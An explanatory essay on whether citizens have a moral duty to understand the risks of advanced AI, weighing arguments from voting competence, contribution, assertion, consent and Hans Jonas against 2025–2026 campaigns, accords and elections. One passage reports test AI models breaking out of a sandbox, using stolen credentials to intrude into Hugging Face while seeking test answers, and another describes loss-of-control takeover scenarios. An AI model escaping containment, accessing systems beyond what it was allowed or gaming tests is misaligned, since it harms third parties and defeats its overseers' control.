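# Whether citizens have a duty to understand the risks of advanced AI, and what that understanding must include

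## What is being asked of citizens, and why now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming and planning. A few companies build the most capable systems, and many of their employees believe that later versions could cause harm on a very large scale. Governments have to decide whether to slow this work down, regulate it or leave it alone. Democratic governments decide on behalf of citizens, most of whom have never studied AI. The *duty to understand* is the supposed moral duty of citizens, owed to themselves or to others, to gain some grasp of the risks of advanced AI. Philosophers have written little about it directly.

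The worry that citizens cannot understand what they are asked to judge is older than computers. In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the modern world had grown too complex for the public to play the part that democratic theory gave it. The philosopher John Dewey was more hopeful. He thought a good press could make the public better informed and so improve democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl took up the same problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Citizens could not master the physics, the command systems and the military doctrine, and mistakes could be catastrophic. Dahl still rejected rule by expert "guardians", because knowing about weapons does not make someone an expert in morals or politics, and nobody can be sure that the experts are disinterested. An essay in the British magazine Prospect (2026) retells this history and adds that in the 2008 banking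 crisis, at least some people inside the firms understood the financial products that baffled politicians. By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work.

### The basic terms

*Advanced AI* means AI systems that match or exceed today's most capable ones and can do a wide range of work with little supervision. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass death or the lasting loss of self-government. If a terrorist group used an AI system to develop a new biological weapon and released it, the result could be a catastrophe in this sense, even though most of humanity would probably survive.

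*Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the standard example, in which AI systems become capable enough to permanently take power from humans. Humanity then dies out, either because the systems remove a possible rival or as a side effect of their pursuing goals that don't include human survival. The example depends on *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The paper calls for an international halt to work that could lead to this outcome, while other experts think the danger is remote or imaginary.

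*Superintelligence* has no settled definition. Scher and colleagues use it to mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses it for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The United States government has recently added to the confusion with an executive order of 29 September 2026, which, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, directs officials to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order also calls for a federal definition, and unless that definition is narrow, the term will cover quite ordinary software. Voters who hear that a politician supports or opposes superintelligence now need to find out which meaning the politician has in mind.

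### The public decisions of 2025 and 2026

In just over a year, campaigners, companies and politicians have asked citizens for different things. Some want them to decide whether to consent to superintelligence. Others want them to support tools that could slow AI development later, or to trust companies that have promised to check themselves. Americans also voted in November 2026, and the winners have since been giving them interpretations of what they voted for.

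On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that scientists, clergy, retired officials and celebrities had backed a one-sentence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a request for citizens' consent. If scientists are to certify safety, citizens must be judging something else, presumably whether superintelligence is worth having at all and on what terms. But the statement includes no measure of buy-in, and it leaves open whether consent from people who know almost nothing about superintelligence would count.

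The campaign offered a poll of Americans instead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the institute, reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because a person may dislike unregulated development and still want superintelligence soon, under rules. The relevant figure for the ban is the 64% who thought superintelligence should wait.

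On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a rough count that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm had signed by that evening, though the share among their best-known people was much higher. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to settle the pace of progress, and he thinks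 this is impossible while the public and policymakers lack the information. Providing that information would do little for his goal unless people also took it in.

Two months later President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and allows that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law as the technology evolves. Citizens have no role in the accord except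 as an audience. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said the accord should give people more confidence, but it is hard for them to judge whether it should without some idea of what the controls are supposed to prevent.

In the elections of 3 November, voters decided local and state measures on data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems. AI itself was not on the ballot, and these measures were the nearest thing to it, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Voters passed 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centers. Of the successful measures, 21 were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules, but voters' opposition was still clear. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their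 vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, although voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Most voters also think that AI does more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Probably not much of the opposition to data centers concerned catastrophic risk. Some campaigners hold that data centers stand for a larger fear of AI, and that may well be true for some voters, since a building is easier to vote against than a research programme. But Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults that asked opponents to explain their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, noise and other damage to the quality of life in 15%, and utility bills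 in 10%. A broad distrust of AI and its industry came up in 13%.

Politicians have drawn larger conclusions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that the results were an early sign of a bigger "AI earthquake". In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist and set up a new government agency. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that after the election Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass a ban and a pause, along with a national moratorium on data centers. So a woman in Ohio who voted to protect her well water may find that she is helping to end a line of research she has never heard of. She might be delighted,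 but she might also have wanted a say in it.

### What kind of duty?

When someone says that a citizen ought to have looked into the risks of advanced AI, "ought" can mean several things, and people who argue about informed citizenship often shift from one meaning to another.

A moral duty need not be a legal one. Many countries legally require citizens to serve on juries, and Australia requires them to vote. But betraying a friend's secret is wrong even though no law requires anyone to keep it. Citizens could likewise have a moral duty to understand the risks of AI without being required to pass a test before voting. A good argument against such a test would therefore not show that the moral duty doesn't exist.

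It also matters to whom a citizen owes this duty, because that determines who may complain if she neglects it. Perhaps she owes it to herself, because she wants to run her own life and her work and safety are at stake. Duties to oneself have always seemed suspect, since the person who is owed a duty can waive it, and she could therefore release herself. Their defenders reply that self-respect cannot be waived. If she owes the duty only to herself, nobody else may complain about her ignorance. She may instead owe it to her fellow citizens, who could then complain because her vote helps to impose a policy on them. On this view, a person who never votes or campaigns might not have the duty at all.

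The duty may also be owed to people who have no vote in America today. A family in Nairobi and people born in 2080 would both bear the consequences if American policy on AI went badly wrong. The campaigners of 2025 speak of a global consensus, but their poll covers one country, and the employees' letter went to one government. Anyone who thinks Americans have any duties to outsiders should think they have one here. Whom the duty is owed to also affects what citizens need to understand. A citizen thinking of herself might reasonably study what AI will do to her trade, but one who owes something to later generations has to give existential risk more of her time, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

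It also matters whether the duty is strict or imperfect. A strict duty requires a specific act, and failing to do it is wrong. For example, a man who has promised to repay a loan on Friday must repay it on Friday. An *imperfect duty*, a notion best known from Kant, requires people to pursue an end but leaves open how, when and how much they do for it. Charity is the usual example. If the duty to understand is strict, everyone who reached election day without learning about AI has done wrong, including a nurse who spent the year looking after her dying father. If it is imperfect, she has done nothing wrong, but a man who resolves never to think about the subject has.

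The imperfect version of the duty is much easier to believe, but its obvious weakness is that people can always put off learning until next year. For most good causes, that delay is fine. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has said Congress has "maybe a year" to act. If he is anywhere near right, citizens lose much of their freedom to choose when to learn, though they can still choose how and how much.

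### Awareness, knowledge and understanding

The duty is to *understand* the danger, which requires more than having heard of it or being able to recite facts about it. An incident in July 2026, shortly before the employees' letter, illustrates how these three differ.

A citizen who has seen a headline about an AI that escaped and hacked a company is *aware* of a risk. But she could not name the company, and she might believe a friend who told her the story came from a film.

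She comes to *know* something about it when she reads a report such as Nolan's. OpenAI was testing its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, and it admitted that both broke out of the closed test environment. They reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials and other means to enter the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said at the time that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the testing. Our citizen can take all this on trust, remember it and repeat it correctly without understanding what it means.

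She *understands* the risk when she sees how these facts are connected and what would have changed if some of them had been different. The models were working on a test, and they sought the answers by a route that OpenAI had tried to close. This required a system that pursues a target with enough skill to get past a barrier, but not one that hates people, and she can see that the same barrier would be weaker against a more skilled system. She can explain why it matters that the victim noticed before the developer did, and why a hospital with poor security might have fared worse than a technology company. She can also explain that people did regain control, since Hugging Face ended the intrusion and OpenAI says that it deactivated the unreleased model, and that an argument from this incident to human extinction needs further premises. A fair way to test her understanding is to ask whether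 shutting down that one model would have removed the danger, a question the article did not raise.

Understanding is harder to pass on than facts, because the hearer has to fit the facts together herself. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, relies on something like this in an opinion article, *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*. He writes that popular sovereignty depends on each of us being able to compare proposals and reach an informed conclusion. He holds that insights are worth more than answers, so citizens who let AI systems supply their opinions have given up what matters. This is an ideal, and he brings no evidence that most people live up to it or could. But the distinction between answers and insights explains why a poll is a poor guide to whether the public has understood anything. The majority that expects more harm than good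 from AI may include both people who could pass the test above and people who only remember a headline, and the percentage would be the same whatever the mix.

Citizens can understand the dangers of AI even though, as Amodei admitted, its builders do not understand how the systems work inside. A walker who knows that a cliff path gives way after heavy rain, and so avoids it, understands the risk without knowing any geology. The builders' ignorance is itself part of what citizens need to understand, because if builders cannot tell why a model does what it does, they have less warning of what it will do next.

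## Why might citizens have such a duty?

Most of the arguments that could support a duty to understand the risks of advanced AI come from writing on other subjects, usually voting or climate change. They start from different facts about a person: that she votes, buys things, talks to her neighbours, or wants to stay alive. An argument that starts from voting, for example, may be sound but not apply to someone who doesn't vote.

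### Competence

Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher, begins by imagining five juries in a murder trial. The ignorant jury ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant on a coin toss. The irrational jury listens to the evidence but follows a conspiracy theory. The impaired jury tries hard to understand the evidence, fails, and guesses. The immoral jury convicts a woman because the jurors despise women, and the corrupt jury convicts her because someone has bribed them. He thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts. Even if a jury convicts the right person by tossing a coin, it still has no authority over her.

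He generalises this into the *competence principle*: we should presume that a high-stakes political decision is illegitimate unless the people who make it do so competently and in good faith. The stakes are high if the decision could take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or badly harm their prospects. Brennan uses the principle to defend *epistocracy*, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Finlay Malcolm, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, accepts the principle but wants everyone to keep the vote. He derives a duty from it instead:

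1. A high-stakes political decision is legitimate only if competent people make it in a competent way.
2. An election is a high-stakes political decision, and voters make it.
3. So voters ought to be competent and to vote in a competent way.

According to Malcolm, a competent voter weighs the evidence about which party would bring about the better outcome from her point of view, whether she cares about herself, her country or both. She does not let prejudice distort the evidence, and she votes according to her conclusion. If she ignores that conclusion she fails, as does a juror who reasons carefully to a verdict and then tosses a coin.

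Elections can have high stakes. Brennan's example is Germany in 1933, where he thinks any reasonably well-informed voter could have foreseen much of what the Nazis went on to do. Malcolm finds this somewhat controversial and adds a British example. A study published in 2017 linked limits on health and social care spending to nearly 45,000 more deaths than expected in England between 2012 and 2014. In the 2017 general election, Labour promised to restore the money and the Conservatives did not. Malcolm allows that the study may be wrong, but a choice between governments can clearly affect whether some people live.

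In other respects a voter is much worse placed than a juror. A court takes jurors away from their work, shows them the evidence, lets lawyers on both sides attack it, and tells them what question they have to answer. A voter has to find the evidence in her free time, and she is choosing between bundles of policies on dozens of subjects. She may be ignorant because nobody helped her, which makes her less blameworthy than a juror who is still ignorant at the end of a trial and must have chosen not to pay attention. This doesn't defeat the argument, because the defendant's complaint is about the verdict, however hard the jurors found the case.

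A bigger gap in the argument is the step from the electorate to the individual. The competence principle applies to the body that decides. A jury can reach a sound verdict even if one juror pays no attention, and a large electorate might choose well even if many of its members know little, provided that their mistakes cancel out. So even if citizens have a right to a competent electorate, it does not follow that every voter has to be competent. Malcolm takes this step with little argument, and it needs a further premise about what each person owes to a joint undertaking.

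This argument assumes that AI's risks are at stake when people vote, which is doubtful. In November 2026 they mostly weren't, and a voter could decide competently about data centers without having heard of loss of control. The risks would be at stake in a race for Congress if one candidate would vote for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the other against it. But where the candidates agree or have no view, nothing a voter learns about AI can help her choose between them. Candidates often have no view because voters have never asked for one, so widespread ignorance can keep a subject out of an election. The competence principle can't remedy this, because it applies only to decisions that people actually make.

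A voter who wants to leave the companies alone needs to be as competent as one who wants to stop them. Someone might object that only a ban would take liberty and property by force, from the companies, so only people who vote for a ban need to know what they are doing. But Brennan's wording also covers decisions that badly harm people's prospects, and Malcolm's British example concerns a government that withheld money.

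The argument applies only to people who vote. Brennan has recommended that ignorant citizens abstain, so someone who dreads the subject could satisfy him by not voting. His principle also protects only citizens, so a family in Nairobi that would suffer from a bad American decision cannot appeal to it.

*On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) fills both gaps by starting from voters' power instead of from juries. Voters together have power over other people and are responsible for how they use it. They should therefore care how their decision affects those people, which requires being able to assess the effects. Ideally, they also consider foreigners and future generations. Abstaining affects others too, so it doesn't remove this responsibility. If a xenophobic party wins because its opponents stayed at home, its victims can fairly complain that voting would have been only a small burden for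 those opponents. In most competitive elections, then, an ignorant citizen ought to inform herself and vote.

This is a better foundation than the jury, though one of the paper's examples shows that informing voters may achieve little. Some Americans voted for George W. Bush in 2000 because he promised a humbler foreign policy, and three years later he invaded Iraq. A voter who studies AI and picks the candidate with the best policy on it could be similarly disappointed, particularly if the policy concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

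### Contribution

People who never vote still affect others when they drive, shop and pay for subscriptions. In 1986 the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that our ancestors could live virtuous lives partly because they were ignorant. They had little effect on distant people and no means of finding out about it. A modern driver has to check that nobody is standing behind the car, but he can also find out what his driving does to the air and the world economy, and Dennett thought that, under our ethical traditions, being able to find out such things obliges us to do so. He found the result overwhelming, because we now hear a thousand cries for help a day instead of the one drowning man's cry that moral philosophers like to ask about.

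Vanderheiden (2016), in *The Obligation to Know*, accepts that nobody can answer every cry, but argues for a limited obligation to learn about one's own part in harmful practices. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ought to take care not to harm others.
2. They cannot take care without making a reasonable effort to find out what their actions help to cause.
3. Many everyday actions help to cause harm far away, and information about this is available.
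4. So people ought to make a reasonable effort to learn about the harms to which they contribute.

Vanderheiden illustrates this with a shopper who hates slavery but buys a garment made by slaves. The shopper could have found this out online, but didn't think to look because he had no idea that any clothes sold in his country were made by slaves. Vanderheiden grants that such a person is harder to blame, but denies that being unaware of one's own ignorance is a general excuse, because that would give people a reason to stay ignorant.

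It is far from obvious that an AI user contributes to catastrophic risk in this way. A programmer who pays a monthly fee to use an AI system is funding a company that is building more capable ones, and if one of those caused a catastrophe, she would have helped to pay for its development. But her case differs from the shopper's, because slaves had already suffered to produce the garment, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened and perhaps none will. It also differs from the driver's, because exhaust fumes do their damage without any further decision, while her fee can lead to a catastrophe only if executives choose to build a dangerous system and officials choose to allow it.

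Neither difference removes her duty. Vanderheiden holds that people can be negligent even when luck prevents an injury. The driver ought to check behind the car even though nobody is there on most days, because a duty to look cannot depend on what one finds. The executives make their own choices, but so do slaveholders, and a customer who pays slaveholders still shares responsibility for the result. The choices of others do make her share smaller, and so presumably reduce how much effort anyone can demand of her.

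People are involved with AI to very different degrees, and a duty based on contribution should vary accordingly. A student who plans a holiday with a free chatbot pays nothing and may even cost the company money, though she adds to the user numbers that impress investors. The programmer pays, but an investor who helps finance the next, more powerful system contributes much more and expects to profit if the gamble succeeds. A man whose pension fund holds shares in technology companies he has never thought about is closer to the shopper. Vanderheiden similarly holds that everyone should know how racist remarks do harm, but that only people who serve food need to know the dietary rules of local religious minorities, since only they could break those rules for somebody else.

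He thinks states and companies have a heavier obligation than any individual because they can process far more information and their decisions matter more. He takes up Talbot Page's argument about toxic chemicals. A firm that makes a possibly toxic product gambles with the health of its workers, its customers and the public, so it must do the research itself if nobody yet knows whether the product is toxic. An AI company, unlike its customers, is in much the same position as Page's firm when it releases a system it doesn't understand.

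The contribution argument applies to the programmer wherever she lives and whether or not she votes. It does not apply to a farmer who has never used or financed AI, however much he stands to lose. The programmer also seems able to escape the duty by cancelling her subscription, without learning anything. Vanderheiden would reply that people may owe help to those in danger even if they had no part in causing it. That is plausible, but such a duty is a duty of humanity, which does not depend on contribution.

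### The vote as an assertion

Giavazzi (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Responsibilities of Voters* that people ought to have adequate grounds for their votes, because they ought to have adequate grounds for what they assert. Elections and referendums settle what a country should do, so a person who votes for one option in effect asserts that the country should take that course rather than the other. Other people may therefore ask her how she knows, just as they may ask someone who announces that a bridge is safe.

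This is a claim about how people should use their votes, and Giavazzi knows that many voters don't think of voting this way. He relies on the philosopher David Estlund's point that if votes expressed no support for anything, even a unanimous result would give a country no guidance on what to do next. It is also not enough for voters to report their own wishes. If someone asks a man on a diet what it would be best for him to eat, "I would like pasta" does not answer the question. A businessman who votes for a candidate only because she will cut his taxes makes a similar mistake. On this account, protest voters and tactical voters are making insincere assertions, although Giavazzi accepts that they may have good moral reasons for doing so.

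Philosophers disagree about how good the grounds for an assertion must be. Some think that people may assert only what they know. By that standard, anyone who votes for the wrong option has failed, however carefully they thought about it. Giavazzi uses a milder standard, which requires voters to have a justified belief. Voters should have information that is not obviously false, some idea of what the options involve and how they would affect the community, and a sense of what is at stake.

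An advantage of applying this theory to AI is that it ties what a voter must understand to the question she is voting on. The woman in Ohio who voted to protect her well water asserted nothing about superintelligence, so a politician who cites her vote in favour of a ban attributes to her a view she didn't express. In a referendum on the ban, she would need to know what danger its supporters had in mind. Elections to Congress fit the theory less neatly, as Giavazzi more or less concedes, because a candidate may have forty policies and hardly any voter has grounds for all of them.

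Giavazzi acknowledges that the argument is weak where it moves from lacking grounds to doing wrong. A man in a pub who declares without evidence that it will rain tomorrow breaks a norm of assertion but wrongs nobody. Groundless assertions usually do wrong by misleading people, and a secret ballot misleads almost no one. To establish a moral duty, Giavazzi therefore needs another premise, taken from some account of why democracy is valuable.

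The argument is stronger for people who make assertions in the ordinary sense. Someone who tells thousands of followers that AI will kill them all, or that only a fool could believe this, ought to have some reason for saying so. This applies even to people who never vote or who live on the other side of the world.

### What fellow citizens owe each other

*The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself* (Bøyum 2018) gives a reason why each voter should do her part, which Malcolm's argument lacked. Bøyum argues that citizens have a right to have power over them used competently, and that voters hold such power together. Someone who votes without trying to educate herself shows contempt for her fellow citizens, so she owes them that effort. Bøyum compares voters to Caesar's sixty assassins, who were all responsible for his death even though fifty-nine would have been enough to kill him. Voters may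 not accept the comparison, since each of them has so little effect on the result.

The duty is imperfect, like charity, but others can demand it, as they can demand respect. Philosophers usually keep these two features apart. People normally get credit for each charitable act, and nobody in particular can demand one. In Bøyum's view, fellow citizens can demand that a voter care about her political education, but not that she read a certain report this week. She is to blame only if she gives up on educating herself altogether. A man who claims to educate himself politically by drinking beer and watching *Baywatch* would have to explain convincingly how this works, and he probably can't. A man who makes no effort and votes as his well-informed wife tells him to hasn't done his part either. But a citizen who tries hard and still ends up with false beliefs, through no fault of her own, has shown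 the others respect.

This argument does not require citizens to learn about AI, because it leaves them free to choose what they study. Bøyum thinks the content of the duty must stay open, and while he recommends serious news, official documents and some social science, he admits that history, climate science, fiction or travel might also serve. A voter who has spent ten years on water policy has surely met her obligation, yet she may know nothing about AI. The argument supports a duty to understand the risks of advanced AI only if we add that these risks are so grave, and the decisions about them so near, that no serious political education could leave them out. People who think the danger is imaginary will reject this premise, but they could hardly do so responsibly without looking into the risks at least a little.

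Bøyum connects the duty with taking part in government, "if only through voting", so it is unclear what he would expect of someone who takes no part. *You Ought to Know Better* (2018) addresses this case. It defends a duty to stay ready to take part in politics whenever morality calls for it, though weightier considerations can override this duty. A non-voter who would not recognise such an occasion is not ready. If the decisive moment for AI came as a sudden emergency, people who had never thought about the subject would have little time to start.

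Another argument starts from the common stock of words and ideas that everyone shares, including non-voters. Joshi and McKenna, in *The Duty to Listen*, take this idea from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, who held that nobody's beliefs are a private matter, because each generation inherits this stock and passes it on. They argue that everyone benefits from the stock and so has a duty to help maintain it. Since people can't do this without listening well, even to views they dislike, everyone has an imperfect duty to listen well. In their view, a good listener weeds out bad arguments, helps to improve promising ones and accepts good evidence. They cite psychological work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people are lazy about checking their own reasons but fairly good at spotting the flaws in other people's.

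Someone who relies on what others have found out but never helps to find anything out is free-riding, like a fisherman who takes whatever he wants from a lake while his neighbours limit their catch. Joshi and McKenna add that the free-rider cannot make up for this by giving money to Oxfam.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells her brother over dinner that her employer has been skipping safety tests. If she tells nobody else, the information goes no further unless he takes it seriously, so he ought to listen and question her closely. He should also consider who gains from which mistakes. Joshi and McKenna mention a military contractor who profits when the public exaggerates a threat, although he needs the public to be right about most other things. An AI company might likewise profit if people underestimated the danger of its products.

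This gives nearly everyone some duty, but a rather slight one. The brother has to respond well to what his sister tells him, but he does not have to look for more. Joshi and McKenna also accept that there are many stocks of knowledge and that people have different stakes in them. A person who will never visit Bogotá has little reason to help preserve knowledge of its good barbershops. But if AI really does endanger everyone, then everyone has a stake in knowledge about that danger.

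### What one owes oneself

The simplest argument seems to be one from prudence. AI may endanger a person's job, savings or life, and she owes it to herself to understand how, so that she can protect herself better. This argument works well for dangers she can avoid. A translator who sees what AI can do may retrain, and a pensioner who knows that AI can imitate his grandson's voice may avoid being scammed. The argument works badly for extinction, because one person can do nothing alone to survive it, so understanding the risk would not make her safer.

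Kant gives a less selfish version of the argument, that we owe it to ourselves to develop our natural powers. Bøyum notes that philosophers have used this to argue for a duty to educate oneself. But a person could fulfil that duty by learning Greek, without learning anything about AI. An argument from autonomy applies more directly to AI. People choose careers, have children and save for old age on the assumption that the world will stay more or less as it is. Someone who has never examined that assumption has left a large part of her life to chance. She might reasonably reply that she has always lived that way, and that she never examined the risk of nuclear war either.

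Much of the public argument about AI concerns consent. In a February 2026 column for the South African news site Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, who complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without asking them. Harris says the heads of the leading AI companies see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet, though he names none of them in the quoted passage. Sidley wants a public vote but admits he has no idea what question should be on the ballot.

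If nobody may impose a grave risk on people without their informed consent, and AI companies are doing so, as this complaint says, then the companies ought to stop, or at least explain the risk and ask for consent. It doesn't follow that people have a duty to understand the risk, even though they can't give informed consent without understanding it. In medicine, informed consent is a patient's right, and most of the duties that go with it belong to doctors. A surgeon who wants to remove a man's kidney has to tell him what the operation involves. If the man is too frightened to listen, he hasn't wronged the surgeon, and the surgeon can't treat his ignorance as consent.

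The first premise also needs to be narrowed. People constantly impose small risks on each other, for instance by driving, and if everyone had to agree beforehand, one person could have blocked the use of electricity. The premise is believable only for grave risks that people could avoid imposing. Anyone who thinks the danger from AI is remote will deny that it is such a risk.

AI differs from surgery in two ways that give citizens a duty to understand its risks. First, people cannot accept the risk only for themselves. If 60% of voters approved superintelligence in a referendum, the other 40% would also have to live with it or die from it. Each person who voted yes would be helping to consent on behalf of others, so she would need to understand her decision for the same reason a juror does. Second, a surgeon has to wait for the patient's consent, but AI companies carry on until somebody stops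 them. Ignorance does not protect people from AI as it protects the patient, so they have good reason to learn enough to object. It would be unfair to say they owe this to the companies, though, just as a man who may have to study property law to stop his neighbour driving across his lawn doesn't owe that to the neighbour.

So consent is primarily a right to be asked. It carries a duty to understand only when a person's answer also decides the matter for other people.

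### The reach of technology

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology makes knowledge a prime duty. Traditional ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human action did not reach much further, but technology can now affect the whole planet and future generations, sometimes irreversibly. Jonas held that people are responsible for as much as they have power over, and that they cannot use a power responsibly if they don't know its effects. Their knowledge should therefore match the scale of their action.

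Jonas recognized that people learn how to do things faster than they learn what the consequences will be, so their foresight never quite catches up with their power. He therefore made recognizing our own ignorance part of the duty, and he wanted decision-makers to give gloomy forecasts more weight than cheerful ones when humanity's future was at stake. His argument applies unusually well to AI, which its own builders don't fully understand. It also covers people born in 2080, whom Brennan's principle leaves out.

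This argument is weakened by its use of "we", because humanity as a whole may have enormous power over the future, but an individual bus driver has almost none. Vanderheiden criticises writers on climate ethics for a similar shift from states to individuals. They ask when ignorance about greenhouse gases stopped being an excuse for states, but answer as if every citizen should have read the scientific reports that states commissioned. If power creates the duty to know, most of the duty falls on those with the most power, here the AI companies and the governments that could restrain them. The bus driver has a share only because he belongs to a public that chooses such a government. Jonas himself doubted that democratic publics would rise to the task.

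### Who has the duty?

The table applies the arguments to four people: a voter and a non-voter in a country that could restrain the leading AI companies, a heavy user who pays for AI and does not vote, and a person abroad who has no say in that country's policy.

| Argument | Voter | Non-voter | Heavy AI user | Person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, if the result could affect AI policy | No | No | No |
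| Contribution | Only as a user or investor | Only as an investor or occasional user | Yes | Only as a user or investor |
| Assertion | Yes, on the question on the ballot | Only for public claims | Only for public claims | Only for public claims |
| Respect for fellow citizens | Yes, with a choice of subjects | A duty to stay ready, at most | A duty to stay ready, at most | Only towards his own fellow citizens |
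| Common knowledge | A duty to listen | A duty to listen | A duty to listen | A duty to listen |
| Consent | A right, and a duty if she votes on the risk itself | A right | A right | A right |
| Reach of technology | A share of the public's duty | A share, since she could vote | A share, since she could vote | Very little |

Voters have the strongest duty, because together they hold power over people who cannot overrule them. The jury cases illustrate this argument, but it does not depend on them. It does depend on voters having something to decide about AI, so a voter may have no such duty in an ordinary local election, while her duty would be hard to deny in a referendum on superintelligence.

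Whether non-voters share this duty depends on whether abstaining is blameless. If Brennan is right, a citizen may ignore the risks of AI as long as she doesn't vote. The opposing view in *On the Moral Duties of Voters* is more convincing, at least in close elections, because a person who could easily help prevent a disaster and doesn't bother is open to blame. A non-voter can hardly know whether she is in that position if she has never looked into the risks.

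The heavy user has a reason to learn about the risks that the other two may not share. She needs to know what her supplier is building with her money and how carefully, but she needs to know much less about what Congress might do. If she also votes, she needs to understand both.

A man in Nairobi who has never used AI has the weakest duty of the four, but he may have the strongest complaint, because the companies haven't asked for his consent and American voters don't answer to him. He can still put pressure on his own government, which may one day have to decide whether to join an international agreement on AI. To that extent, he owes other Kenyans what the American voter owes other Americans.

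## Does one citizen's small influence cancel the duty?

Voters together have power over AI policy, but a single voter has almost none. An American who spends her weekends reading about how humans could lose control of AI will almost certainly get the same president as if she hadn't. Several views conclude from this, or from doubts about what an ordinary citizen could add, that she doesn't need to learn about the risks.

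### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs made the classic case in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He writes that one person's vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017). A citizen benefits from a well-informed electorate if other voters inform themselves, whatever he knows himself, and he can't produce those benefits alone if they don't. His own study makes no noticeable difference to him either way, so he leaves the work to others. They reason as he does, and the election fails to express what the governed really want. *Rational ignorance* means not learning about politics because the learning takes more effort than one person's influence justifies. The same man may spend days comparing cars, because if he chooses badly, he will have to drive a bad car.

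This explains why people know little about politics, but it doesn't show that they have no duty to know more. Someone who finds a lost wallet would also gain more by keeping it, and he still ought to return it. Anyone who denies the duty must also argue that one citizen's study does hardly any good to other people, and whether that is true depends on some numbers.

### What ten hours of study might be worth

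The philosophy paper *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* gives the usual formula for the expected value of voting: EU = Bp − OC. B is the benefit if the voter's candidate wins, p is the chance that her vote decides the election, and OC is the opportunity cost, the value of whatever she gives up to learn and vote.

Estimates of p vary widely. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from the week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, it multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state's electoral votes by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. It estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, while voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had a chance of about 1 in 10 million. *Estimating the Probability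 of Events That Have Never Occurred* also gives about 1 in 10 million for close national elections such as that of 1992, though the chance varied roughly tenfold among states.

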